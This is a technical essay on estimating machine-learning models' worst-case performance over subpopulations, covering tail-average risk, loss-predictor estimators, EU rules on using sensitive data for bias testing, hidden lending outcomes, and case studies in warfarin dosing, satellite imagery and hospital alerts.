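If Z contains only demographic attributes, the result stays close to the concerns of discrimination law and most fairness research, but the search would miss the patients without chest drains and anyone else the model serves badly because of features of the task. Including task features in Z can catch such cases. Li and colleagues mention document-summarising software, whose performance depends partly on demographic characteristics and partly on how abstract the summary has to be, how much it must condense and where in the document the important information lies. If Z includes both age and document length, the search could find a group such as older writers of long documents.

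A more cautious choice is to use every input the model receives. Li and colleagues do this for warfarin, arguing that a dosing model should be reliable for all patients regardless of their demographics, genetic markers or existing conditions. Two patients with identical records may need different doses, so the conditional risk is still an average over different outcomes. This is less true of images. If a photograph determines the right answer, it also determines whether the model is wrong, so the conditional risk for each photograph is either 0 or 1.

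The true answer can also be a core attribute. If it is the only attribute in Z and is either yes or no, the two conditional risks are the false negative rate and the false positive rate. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a model misses 30% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. The overall error rate is 7.5%, but W(10%) is 30%, because the sick are the worst-served tenth of the population. Adding race and sex to Z gives the two rates for each combination of race and sex, which are the rates equalized odds compares. Li and colleagues include the true answer when they test models that sort satellite images into 62 categories of land use, because some categories are much harder to recognise than others. However, nobody knows the true answer when the model is in use, so a hospital cannot send all patients whose disease the model will miss to a specialist for a second opinion,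 as it could with all patients over 80.

Putting both the full input and the true answer into Z is the most conservative choice, but for yes/no errors it gives the evaluator no information beyond the overall error rate, because each person's conditional risk is just their own loss, 0 or 1. In the example, the model is wrong for 8.7% of the population. With α at 20%, the worst group contains all of these people plus 11.3% of the population for whom the model was right, so its error rate is 8.7/20 = 43.5%. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves that, in general, the tail average of yes/no errors is the overall error rate divided by α, capped at 100%. As long as the error rates are below α, this ranks models in exactly the same order as their average error. A graded loss such as squared error avoids this exact equivalence, but the worst group will still mix people the model serves badly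 with people whose loss was high by chance.

### Attributes that nobody recorded

More often, the evaluator has too few attributes. Suppose that A and E in the example differ only in ethnicity, and that nobody recorded it. The evaluator then sees a single combination with 45% of the population and an error rate of 3.1/0.45 = 6.9%. The worst 20% now appears to be D and two thirds of C, with an average of 16% instead of 20.5%. With the limit at 15%, the certificate improves from 39% to 26%, although the model has not changed. A worst-case figure therefore means little without the list of attributes used to compute it, and a vendor could make a model look more robust by recording fewer attributes.

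The reported worst case of 16% is also not an upper limit on the error rate of groups that depend on the missing attribute. E, D and a third of C still make up a fifth of the population, and their average error rate is 20.5%.

Removing ethnicity from the model's inputs does not solve the problem, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) gives an example adapted from a real audit of the Dutch student finance agency. An agency pays smaller grants to students who live with their parents, and looks for fraud with a system that uses type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. To find out whether these inputs are proxies for ethnicity, the agency has to know the students' ethnicity. Testing the inputs one at a time may not be enough, since factors that do not correlate with ethnicity individually can still discriminate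 in combination. Public statistics on postcode areas would probably not be enough either, because they describe all residents, not just the students who receive grants. In the real audit, the auditors had no sensitive data and tested for bias against unprotected categories, which van Bekkum thinks could give an initial impression of any bias.

A proxy can still help the search if the evaluator includes it in Z. Suppose one postcode district contains everyone in E and an equal number of people from A. The district's error rate is 17%, the average of 30% and 4%. The worst 20% now consists of D and the district, with an average error rate of 18.5%, so including the postcode closes a little over half of the gap left by the missing attribute. But checking how good the proxy is requires ethnicity data for at least a sample of people.

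Another approach uses no attributes and instead seeks an upper bound on the loss of every group. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, assume that the population consists of groups whose number, sizes and members are unknown. They consider every reweighting of the population within a set chi-squared divergence of the original (the average squared change in people's relative weights). They prove that if this limit is (1/α − 1)², the highest average loss under any such reweighting is at least as high as the average loss of any group whose share of the population is at least α. The evaluator therefore needs to know only the smallest share a group might have.

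This ceiling can be very high, though Hashimoto and colleagues note that it is tighter when losses differ much more between groups than within them. In the example, with α at 20%, the permitted distance is 16. A reweighting that counts only the model's mistakes has a distance of 1/0.087 − 1, or 10.5, so it is allowed and the ceiling is an error rate of 100%. That is useless for evaluation, but Hashimoto and colleagues designed the method for training, where even a loose bound may push the model in the right direction. The tail average of individual losses gives a lower ceiling. Although it is too blunt to find a badly served group, it shows that no group with at least a fifth of the population can have an error rate above 43.5%, even if nobody recorded who belongs to that group.

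| Core attributes in the example | Average error rate of the worst 20% |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7% |
| All except ethnicity | 16% |
| All except ethnicity, plus postcode | 18.5% |
| All, including ethnicity | 20.5% |
| Full input and true answer | 43.5% |

### Collecting sensitive data under EU law

Data protection law is one reason such attributes are often missing in the European Union. EU directives prohibit discrimination on six grounds: age, gender, disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Van Bekkum explains that the last four are also "special categories" of data, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle forbids organisations to process. The prohibition therefore does not stop an evaluator from crossing age with gender, but it is an obstacle to adding ethnicity. Future of Life Institute's *Article 4a*, an annotated copy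 of the current rule on bias testing, also lists genetic and health data among the special categories, so the prohibition affects searches over clinical attributes too. People can give explicit consent, but van Bekkum argues that in many situations an organisation cannot obtain legally valid consent.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It covered only providers, the organisations that develop a system and put it on the market, and only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or education. These limits left gaps. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the dating app Breeze was both allowed and required to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. The Act does not class dating apps as high-risk, so the developer did not have the exception it needed to make that adjustment.

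The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The exception now extends to deployers (the organisations that use a system) and to AI systems and models that are not high-risk. The stated reason is that harmful bias can also come from deployers' actions and from other systems, such as tools that score applications for public permits. Breeze's developer could presumably rely on the new article.

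The permission is still narrow. Processing must be "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias, a limit that the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep, as the National Law Review reported of their joint opinion in January 2026. The organisation must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
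- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, the article permits bias testing without requiring it.

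These terms seem to suit a fixed list better than an open search. Van Bekkum, writing about the earlier article, which also required strict necessity, expects that providers will have to state precisely which biases they are looking for and use the least intrusive method, perhaps by testing on a subsample. Using data on ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation together, in case they interact, is harder to justify. The best argument for it is probably the earlier example of the model that treats every pair of traits fairly but fails people with a combination of three, since only data that record all three traits for the same people can reveal that failure. The ban on access by other parties may also prevent an outside auditor from running the search, and the duty to delete may mean collecting the data again for the next audit.

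It is also unclear which biases providers may look for. Van Bekkum read the old exception as covering bias in the datasets used for development, but not bias encoded in the model itself. Article 4a keeps the same cross-reference for providers of high-risk systems, but its permission for everyone else refers to possible biases generally. If his reading carries over, a company that uses a high-risk system would have clearer permission to search for the people the system fails than the company that built it, which lawmakers probably did not intend.

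### Choosing the minimum size

Li and colleagues suggest deriving α from the smallest group that the evaluator must protect. For the warfarin model, suppose the aim is to perform well for patients aged 50 or over of every race. The smallest of these groups makes up 5% of the patients in the data, so α is 5%. The result covers that group and all others of similar size, including groups nobody thought of. The choice of α also depends on how much data is available, because a given group size requires more data when the core attributes are more complex.

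If α is too small, the result depends on very few people. In a test set of 2,000, a minimum size of 1% leaves 20 people in the worst group. The error bounds that Li and colleagues prove for their estimates grow in proportion to 1/α, so reducing the minimum size from 20% to 1% makes them twenty times as wide. Conditional risk also has to be estimated, because nobody observes it directly. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a large set of experiments on patient subpopulations, small samples and rare outcomes made the estimates imprecise even for predefined groups, and may have hidden real differences.

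As α shrinks, W(α) also approaches the highest conditional risk of any combination of attributes. The people with that combination may have outcomes that are hard for any model to predict, which is different from being disadvantaged. A version of this problem arises in the same experiments, where the best achievable score differs between subpopulations, making it hard to say what the worst case is.

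If α is too large, averaging can hide a small group's high loss. Suppose W(20%) is 15%, which the evaluator considers tolerable. The model could still be wrong every time for 2% of the population, as long as the other 18% in the worst-served 20% have an average error rate of about 5.6%. A group with a share s smaller than α can have an average loss as high as W(α) × α/s, up to the maximum possible loss. In this example, a group of 5% could have an error rate as high as 60%.

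An evaluator who reports α* has to choose a limit on the loss instead of a minimum size, and α* can be quite sensitive to that limit. In the five-combination example, the certificate is 58% with a limit of 12%, 39% with a limit of 15%, and 21% with a limit of 20%. Reporting α* makes most sense when the limit comes from outside the evaluation, for instance from a clinical judgement about how large a dosing error is safe.

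An evaluator who has no good reason to prefer one size or one limit can plot the whole curve, as Li and colleagues do when they compare models. They also show how to reduce the curve to a single number by averaging W(α) over several sizes, giving more weight to the sizes that matter most. For instance, weighting the worst 10% and the whole population equally would give the model in the example a score of (25 + 8.7)/2 = 16.85%.

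Such averages turn out to be very general. Economists call a measure of risk "coherent" if it meets four conditions:

- It never rates a model as riskier than another whose losses are at least as high for everyone.
- Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the measure.
- Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the measure by that number.
- A weighted average of two sets of losses is no riskier than the same weighted average of their separate risks.

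Li and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, any coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses equals the highest of a set of such weighted averages. An evaluator who accepts the four coherence conditions is therefore committed to some weighting of group sizes, or to the worst result from several weightings, and may as well choose deliberately.

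## Estimating the worst case from a test set

The five-combination example assumed that the evaluator knew the error rate for every combination of attributes. A real test set shows only each person's loss. If the model was wrong about a 62-year-old woman on a low income, her loss is 1, but her conditional risk could be 5% or 50%. With a few large groups, the evaluator could estimate each group's risk by averaging its losses. With continuous attributes or dozens of attributes, most people in the test set have a combination that nobody else shares, so the evaluator has only one loss for each of those combinations.

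To deal with this, Li and colleagues train a second model, a loss predictor, to estimate from the core attributes how badly the first model will do. The loss predictor can learn from people who are similar but not identical. The evaluator then takes the tail average of the predicted losses and corrects it using the actual losses. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) proposed a very similar procedure at about the same time in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, but Li and colleagues dispute that it works.

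### The procedure

The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Split the test set at random into K equal parts, called folds. Li and colleagues use two folds in one experiment, and Subbaswamy and colleagues use ten.
2. Set one fold aside. On the other folds, fit a loss predictor μ̂(Z) by minimising the squared difference between each person's actual and predicted loss. Any learning method will do.
3. On those same folds, find the cut-off q̂ that separates the highest share α of predicted losses from the rest. This step uses only people's attributes, so it can include people whose outcomes nobody knows.
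4. In the fold set aside, predict each person's loss and compute the tail average of the predictions with the dual formula.
5. Flag everyone in that fold whose predicted loss is at least q̂. Add up the actual minus the predicted losses of the flagged people, divide by α times the number of people in the fold, and add the result to the tail average.
6. Repeat with each of the other folds set aside in turn, and average the K results.

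For a fold of m people, the estimate is

ω̂ = min over η of { η + Σ (μ̂(Zᵢ) − η)₊ / (αm) } + Σ over flagged people of (lossᵢ − μ̂(Zᵢ)) / (αm).

Rotating the folds in this way is called cross-fitting. A flexible loss predictor can memorise the losses of the people it was fitted on. If the evaluator applied it to the same people, it would flag the model's individual mistakes, and the estimate would move towards the uninformative average of the worst individual losses. Cross-fitting prevents this and still uses every case. However, each fold has its own loss predictor and so its own flagged group, which makes the final figure an average over K somewhat different groups.

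### What the correction does

Suppose the fold set aside contains 1,000 people, α is 20%, and the cut-off flags exactly 200 of them. Their average predicted error rate is 24%, but the model is actually wrong about only 19% of them. The uncorrected estimate is 24%. The correction is

200 × (0.19 − 0.24) / (0.20 × 1,000) = −0.05,

which brings the estimate down to 19%, the actual error rate of the 200 flagged people.

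This always happens when the cut-off flags exactly a share α of the fold. The tail average is then the flagged people's average predicted loss, and the correction replaces it with their average actual loss, so the predictions affect only who is flagged. Because the cut-off comes from the other folds, it might flag 210 people instead of 200, and the ten extra people would shift the estimate slightly.

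Without the correction, the estimate can be too high or too low. Selecting the highest predictions tends to select people whose predictions are too high by chance, as in this example. But most learning methods also use regularisation, a penalty on complicated patterns that pulls predictions towards the average. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that regularisation can smooth over small regions of high loss and so understate the worst case. Li and colleagues saw signs of this with one of their image models, whose most extreme losses were well above the loss predictor's highest predictions. Some gap is expected, because the predictor estimates conditional risk, which is an average.

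The correction cannot help if the loss predictor flags the wrong people. The flagged group is only one of the groups that the worst case ranges over, so its true average loss cannot be higher than W(α), and a poor loss predictor will tend to find a group that is some way below it. In the five-combination example, W(20%) was 20.5%. Suppose the loss predictor gives high predictions to D but not to E, and flags all of D and a third of B. The corrected estimate will be about

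(10 × 20 + 10 × 6)/20 = 13%,

so the model passes a limit of 15% that it should fail. A useless loss predictor would flag a random fifth of the population and report the overall error rate, 8.7%.

A fail is stronger evidence than a pass. A high corrected estimate comes from the actual losses of people whom the evaluator flagged without looking at those losses, so apart from sampling error and small errors in the cut-off, it means that a badly served group exists. A low estimate can mean that the model does well for everyone, or that the loss predictor missed the people the model serves badly. Trying several kinds of loss predictor removes some of the risk of missing them, but the highest of several estimates will be high partly by luck.

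This matters even more for the robustness certificate α*. Li and colleagues estimate α* by finding the group size at which the uncorrected curve of estimated worst cases meets the limit on loss. If regularisation has flattened the predicted losses, the estimated α* will be too small and the model will look more robust than it is. They prove a bound on the relative error of the estimate, but the bound becomes very loose for small groups. I think "certificate" is too strong a word for an estimate of this kind.

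### The confidence interval

The variance estimate for each fold has two parts:

σ̂² = Var[(μ̂(Z) − q̂)₊]/α² + Var[τ̂(Z)(loss − μ̂(Z))],

where τ̂ is 1/α for flagged people and 0 for everyone else. After averaging σ̂² over the folds, the evaluator reports ω̂ ± 1.96 σ̂/√n as a 95% confidence interval, where n is the size of the whole test set.

Suppose the example has five folds of 1,000 people, all with similar results. Actual losses contribute about 0.19 × 0.81/0.20 = 0.77 to the variance, and the spread of predicted losses probably contributes much less. The standard error is then about √(0.77/5,000), or 1.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 16.6% to 21.4%. This is about as precise as measuring the error rate of 1,000 people, the number flagged across the five folds. With α at 1%, the evaluator would flag only 50 people, and the same error rate would have a margin of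 about 11 points either way.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for a loss predictor that flags the wrong people, so its validity depends on how accurate the loss predictor is.

### How accurate the loss predictor has to be

Li and colleagues prove that, for large test sets, the corrected estimate has an approximately normal distribution around the true worst case, with an error that shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n:

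√n (ω̂ − W(α)) → N(0, σ²).

The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The losses have a finite variance, and the variance among people with the same attributes is bounded.
- The loss predictor's largest error, over all attribute values, shrinks faster than n^(−1/3), and so does the error in the cut-off.
- Conditional risk has a positive density at the cut-off, so that no sizeable part of the population has exactly that risk.

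The loss predictor's error can therefore shrink more slowly than the final estimate's error. Suppose its predictions are off by at most ε. It can then misclassify only people whose conditional risk is within about ε of the cut-off. The share of such people is roughly proportional to ε, and swapping one for another changes the group's total loss by an amount also proportional to ε, so the error in the estimate is proportional to ε². With a million test cases, a prediction error of n^(−1/3) is 0.01. Its square is 0.0001, while the sampling error is around 0.001, so the loss predictor's mistakes hardly matter. In the uncorrected estimate, a prediction error of 0.01 can carry over in full, which would be ten times the sampling error.

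The assumption about density fails when all the attributes are discrete. In the five-combination example, the cut-off for the worst 20% is the error rate of C, so everyone in C, 15% of the population, is tied at the cut-off. Subbaswamy and colleagues break such ties by adding a tiny random number to each predicted loss. In the example, this would flag a random third of C. It changes the worst case by no more than the largest number added, which was 0.00001 in their experiments.

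The assumption about the loss predictor is harder to satisfy and to check. It concerns the largest error anywhere, including for rare combinations of attributes, and learning usually slows down as the number of attributes grows. Li and colleagues therefore prove another bound, in which the number of attributes does not appear. If losses lie between 0 and B, then for each fold

|ω̂ − W(α)| ≤ (2/α) { √[Δ(μ̂) − Δ(μ̄)]₊ + ‖μ̄ − μ‖ + C·B·(2K log(2/δ)/n)^(1/4) }

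with probability at least 1 − 5δ (the theorem's statement has 1 − 3δ, but the proof supports only the weaker figure). Here Δ is the mean squared error in predicting losses on the fold set aside, μ̄ is the best loss predictor of the chosen type, μ is the true conditional risk, and C is an unspecified constant. The bound adds up how far the fitted loss predictor falls short of the best one of its type, how far that best one is from the truth, and the sampling error.

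This suits deep neural networks, which often predict well on new data even though they are so flexible that bounds based on model complexity are uninformative. An evaluator could then define subpopulations by features of an image or a written description. But the distance between μ̄ and μ is unknown in practice, and the sampling term is very large. With α at 20%, five folds, 5,000 test cases and δ at 1%, it is 3.2 even if C is only 1, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound gives a reason to expect the method to work with a good loss predictor and a great deal of data, but an evaluator with a test set of ordinary size could not use it to certify a model.

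### A simulation with a reversed group

Li and colleagues checked their method on simulated data for which they could calculate the right answer. Each simulated person has five independent, normally distributed inputs, and a fixed linear rule turns these into a label of +1 or −1. The rule reverses for the 5% of people whose first input is above 1.645. A model that has learned the majority's rule will therefore do badly on this group.

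The model they evaluated was another linear rule with randomly chosen weights. Its loss was the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − label × score), which penalises wrong answers and right ones that lack confidence. The only core attribute was the first input, and α was 30%. They calculated the true worst case by brute force, averaging the loss over 100,000 simulated people for each of 150,000 values of the first input, and got 0.647. They then ran the estimation 40 times at each of nine sample sizes, from 1,000 to 256,000. Each time, they used half of the sample to fit a loss predictor made of decision trees and the other half to evaluate. The estimates approached 0.647 as the samples grew.

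This simulation is a fairly easy test because there is only one core attribute and the reversed group can make up at most a sixth of the worst-served 30%. The plotted results are also labelled with the notation for the uncorrected estimate, so the simulation seems to support using a loss predictor but not to test the correction or the confidence interval.

### The dispute over the other estimator

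The procedure of Subbaswamy and colleagues also lets the evaluator require the worst group to have the same mix of some attributes, such as age and diagnosis, as the whole population. Without this requirement, it estimates the same W(α) as the procedure of Li and colleagues and uses the same correction. The two then differ only in the tail average, for which Li and colleagues search for the best η within the held-out fold, whereas Subbaswamy and colleagues use the cut-off η̂ already found on the other folds.

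Subbaswamy and colleagues claim that their estimate is "debiased", meaning that small errors in the loss predictor and the cut-off have no first-order effect on it, a property called Neyman orthogonality. They prove that it converges at the usual 1/√n rate under much the same cube-root condition. Li and colleagues, whose own 2021 conference paper had used the uncorrected estimate, reply that the rival estimator "does not appear debiased". They argue that treating the cut-off as a separate quantity means correcting for errors in it as well. They also argue that the proof of orthogonality is wrong, and that the proof cites Danskin's theorem, which concerns the derivative of an optimum, although the formula contains no optimisation.

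A direct calculation suggests that the estimator is debiased after all. For a given loss predictor and cut-off, its expected value simplifies to

η̂ + E[(μ(Z) − η̂) for flagged people, 0 for others]/α.

Raising the cut-off by a small amount d adds d to the term outside the expectation and takes d off each flagged person's contribution inside it. Flagged people make up a share α of the population, so after dividing by α, the expectation term falls by d and the two changes cancel. A small error in the loss predictor changes only which people near the cut-off are flagged, and for them μ(Z) − η̂ is close to zero. Small errors in the cut-off and the loss predictor therefore have no first-order effect, provided again that no sizeable group lies exactly at the cut-off.

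Li and colleagues still have a point about the proof, which is loosely written and switches midway from 1 − α to α as the symbol for the size of the worst group. But the terms in its derivative do cancel, and citing Danskin's theorem is not as odd as they suggest, because (x)₊ is the maximum of x and zero.

In practice the two estimates should be very close. Suppose α is 20%, the cut-off is a predicted loss of 15%, and it flags 210 people out of 1,000 instead of 200. If the ten lowest predictions among them average 15.2%, the estimate of Subbaswamy and colleagues is higher by 10 × 0.2/200, or 0.01 percentage points. Neither paper compares the two estimators on data. The quality of the loss predictor probably matters far more than the choice of estimator.

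### Outcomes known only for accepted applicants

Both procedures need the loss on every test case, and calculating it requires knowing the outcome. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a hospital may never learn what happened to patients who were later treated elsewhere. The missing outcomes may well belong to the people a model serves worst, since a group whose members were mostly turned away in the past has few recorded outcomes.

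*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that more data of the same kind does not solve this problem. Suppose a lender knows the outcomes of 25% of applicants, half of whom defaulted, and has no other information about anyone. One model predicts that nobody defaults and another that everybody does, so each is wrong about half of the known cases. If none of the other applicants would have defaulted, the average loss in the worst half of the population is 0.25 for the first model and 1 for the second. If all of them would have defaulted, the figures are reversed, but the lender's records are the same.

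The evaluator therefore has to assume something about the hidden outcomes. Mansouri assumes that, among people with the same attributes, the odds of default in the hidden cases are between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds in the known cases. At Γ = 1, the odds are the same in both. Suppose a lender accepted 40% of the applicants in a group, 20% of those accepted defaulted, and the model predicts that everyone in the group will repay. With Γ = 3, between 7.7% and 42.9% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, so the model's error rate for the whole group is between 12.6% and 33.7%.

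Γ has to be chosen using knowledge from outside the data. For example, if an expert sees a default rate of 10% among accepted applicants and believes the rate among similar rejected applicants is between 5% and 20%, the expert is in effect choosing a Γ of 2.25.

Mansouri uses this assumption to derive the exact range of possible tail averages. For a yes/no outcome, each hidden case has only two possible losses. The upper end of the range is calculated by giving the larger loss the highest probability that Γ allows, and the lower end by giving it the lowest. His tail consists of the largest individual losses, whereas W(α) averages the highest conditional risks, so the upper end of his range is also an upper bound on W(α), but the lower end is not a lower bound. The same assumption should also give a range for W(α), because raising a conditional risk never lowers W(α). The evaluator would calculate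 W(α) once with every conditional risk at its upper limit and once with every one at its lower limit, such as 33.7% and 12.6% in the lending example.

Mansouri applied the method to 390,644 loan applications made to LendingClub in 2012, of which 53,367 led to loans with known outcomes. The loss was the squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for default, 0 otherwise). The table shows the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The default-weighted model is a logistic regression that counts each default twice in training.

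| Model | Accepted applicants only | All applicants, Γ = 1 | All applicants, Γ = 2 | All applicants, Γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.703–0.759 | 0.682–0.773 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.770–0.831 | 0.745–0.843 |
| Default-weighted | 0.661 | 0.813 | 0.782–0.833 | 0.757–0.841 |
| Always predicts 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Among accepted applicants, the default-weighted model is easily the best of the three trained models. Among all applicants, it is the worst at Γ = 1. At Γ = 2, gradient boosting beats both others whatever the hidden outcomes were. At Γ = 3, the ranges overlap, so the ranking is no longer certain.

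These figures depend heavily on extrapolation because about 46% of the applicants had recorded credit scores below 660, the company's minimum, and none of them received a loan. The last row of the table shows that a low average in the tail of individual losses does not make a forecast useful. A forecast of 50% for everyone has the lowest tail average because it is never badly wrong, but it gives the lender no information.

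To test the ranges against known answers, Mansouri ran 20 trials. In each, he took the 53,367 loans with known outcomes and hid about 55% of them, in a way that corresponds to Γ = 3. When the analysis also assumed Γ = 3, the estimated ranges contained the true tail average in only 11 to 14 of the 20 trials, depending on the model and the size of the tail. Widening the ranges to allow for sampling error raised this to 19 or 20. For the worst 5%, the unwidened ranges were far enough apart to rank the models in 37 of 60 comparisons, and all 37 rankings were correct. When the analysis assumed Γ = 1 instead, it ranked the models in all 120 comparisons across the 5% and 10% tails, but 16 of those rankings were wrong.

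To choose which hidden outcomes an evaluator should recover first, Mansouri ranks the cases by how uncertain the outcome is under the assumed Γ and by how much it would change the loss beyond the cut-off. In the same loan data, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the gap between the upper and lower estimates, with the model and the cut-off held fixed. Recovering the same number at random removed 16%. A hospital could recover outcomes by linking its records to those of other hospitals, but a lender would have to lend to some of the people it rejected, because their loans were never made.

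## What the search found in drug dosing, satellite images and hospital alerts

Li and colleagues used their estimate to choose between models for two real problems, warfarin dosing and satellite image classification. A later study of hospital alerts also described the worst-served set of patients in terms of groups that a doctor could recognise.

### Warfarin dosing

The right dose of warfarin can differ between patients by a factor of ten, and doctors usually find it by trial and error. Li and colleagues used the records of 4,788 patients whose doctors had already found the right dose this way. The records cover demographics, genetic markers, other medicines, existing conditions and the reason for treatment. In 2009, an international consortium reported that a simple linear formula predicted the dose better, on average, than neural networks and several other complex methods. Li and colleagues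 wanted to know whether the formula also performed well for the patients it served worst.

They first plotted the average squared error by age, by race and by the two together. The error varied a good deal across combinations of age and race, in a way that the plots of either trait alone did not show. Some of the extra variation is probably due to chance, since the combined groups are smaller.

The main comparison was between linear regression, ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients), and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forests and XGBoost. Every recorded feature was a core attribute. Over 50 repetitions with different random seeds, linear regression closely matched the other models at every minimum group size, even at α = 5%. Performance on the worst-served patients was therefore no reason to prefer a complex model, and linear regression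 is easier to inspect.

All four models did badly at that size, with a loss of up to six times the average. Because the loss is a squared error, a sixfold loss means a typical error about 2.4 (√6) times as large as usual. That is strikingly high for an average of conditional risks. If every patient's error followed the same bell curve, the worst 5% of individual squared errors would average 5.6 times the mean by chance alone, but the worst 5% of conditional risks would be no higher than the mean. So either the models get doses badly wrong for patients who can be identified from their records, or the loss predictor had partly memorised individual errors, which cross-fitting is meant to prevent.

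Li and colleagues do not describe the patients in the worst 5%, so a doctor could not act on the result. This group has at most 239 patients, and fewer after excluding those used to train the models. It is also unclear whether the four models perform worst on the same patients. If they do, the most likely explanation is that the records lack something important about these patients, and switching between the four models would not help.

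### Satellite images

The second problem was to classify the use of land or buildings in a satellite image into one of 62 categories. Each image comes with its location, region, year and cloud cover. Li and colleagues computed the worst case on 11,483 images taken up to 2013, then tested the same models on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. This is the only one of the three studies that checked the search's findings against later data.

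They compared four models. Three were trained first on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and then on satellite images. Two of these were versions of a network called DenseNet, labelled ERM and IRM after their training methods, and the third was a network called DPN-68. The fourth model, CLIP WiSE-FT, started from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images. It averages the weights of the original CLIP and a version trained further on satellite images.

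The loss was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct category. A confident mistake therefore adds far more to the loss than an uncertain one.

| Model | Accuracy, to 2013 | Average loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Average loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa 2016–2018 | Average loss, Africa 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
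| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

On the older images, the models had nearly the same accuracy, and DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest worst-case loss, by a margin that grew as the minimum group size shrank. On the later images, CLIP WiSE-FT did best on every measure, while DenseNet IRM had the lowest overall accuracy.

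Li and colleagues got the same result in two further comparisons. They used versions of CLIP WiSE-FT with less of the satellite training mixed in, to match the accuracy of two weaker networks.

| Model | Accuracy, to 2013 | Average loss, to 2013 | Loss in the worst 10%, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT, 24% satellite-trained | 47% | 2.84 | 3.47 | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 48% | 2.84 | 5.05 | 40% |
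| CLIP WiSE-FT, 27% satellite-trained | 51% | 3.07 | 3.54 | 48% |
| VGG-11 | 51% | 3.06 | 6.07 | 45% |

These results are less impressive than they look, because Li and colleagues raised the winning model's average loss before the comparison. CLIP WiSE-FT originally had an average loss of 1.6, far lower than its rivals. They changed its temperature, a setting that controls how confident its predictions are, until its average loss matched the worst rival's. They did this openly, to test whether the worst-case measure could still identify the more robust model. But an evaluator with the original models would have chosen CLIP WiSE-FT on average loss alone.

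The handicap may also have helped CLIP WiSE-FT in the tail. It seems to have made the model less confident, since the model misclassified 62% of the African images but had an average loss there of only 3.08. A model that gave all 62 categories equal probability would have a loss of ln 62, or 4.13, on every image. The other three models had higher average losses than that in Africa, which can happen when a model is confident in wrong answers. A fairer test would have adjusted the confidence of all four models. However, the temperature does not affect accuracy, and CLIP WiSE-FT was still more accurate on the later images, by 3 percentage points overall and 5 in Africa. It was also already known for robustness, so the best choice in all of these comparisons was easy to guess.

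The choice of core attributes changed the size of the worst-case loss but not which model did best. With only region and year, the loss was fairly moderate. Adding the true category raised it steeply for every model. Because some categories are harder than others, part of the fall in accuracy in Africa may come from a changed mix of categories: the 2016–2018 data contain many more African images of housing than the earlier data.

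DenseNet and DPN-68 date from around 2017 and CLIP from 2021, so the figures don't show how well current systems perform on satellite images.

### Hospital deterioration alerts

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria's estimator, which Li and colleagues disputed, became the first stage of a longer procedure called AFISP (Algorithmic Framework for Identifying Subgroups with Performance disparities). In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (2024), Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration applied AFISP to a model that warns when a hospital patient is likely to deteriorate. Deterioration meant death in hospital, an unexpected transfer involving intensive care, or a long unplanned stay in intensive care.

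The researchers built their own model to imitate the Advanced Alert Monitor, a system that reduced deaths when 19 hospitals used it, so the results do not describe the original system. They trained their model on patients from one hospital and tested it on 60,998 stays at five hospitals, to mimic using a model at new sites.

They chose 91 core attributes, which did not include race or income. More than 80 were illnesses, and the rest were age, sex, the hospital's size and trauma level, and the circumstances of admission.

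The measure of performance was AUROC, called AUC in the chest X-ray studies. Across all pairs of one patient who deteriorated and one who did not, it is the share in which the model gives the higher risk score to the patient who deteriorated. AUROC was 0.986 over all stays and 0.919 in the worst 5%. The model ranked 1.4% of pairs wrongly overall and 8.1% in the worst 5%, nearly six times the overall share.

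The AUROC of 0.919 is not strictly a worst case, because AFISP computes it for the 5% of patients with the highest expected loss. A different 5% could have a lower AUROC, since AUROC depends on comparisons between patients and is not an average of their individual losses.

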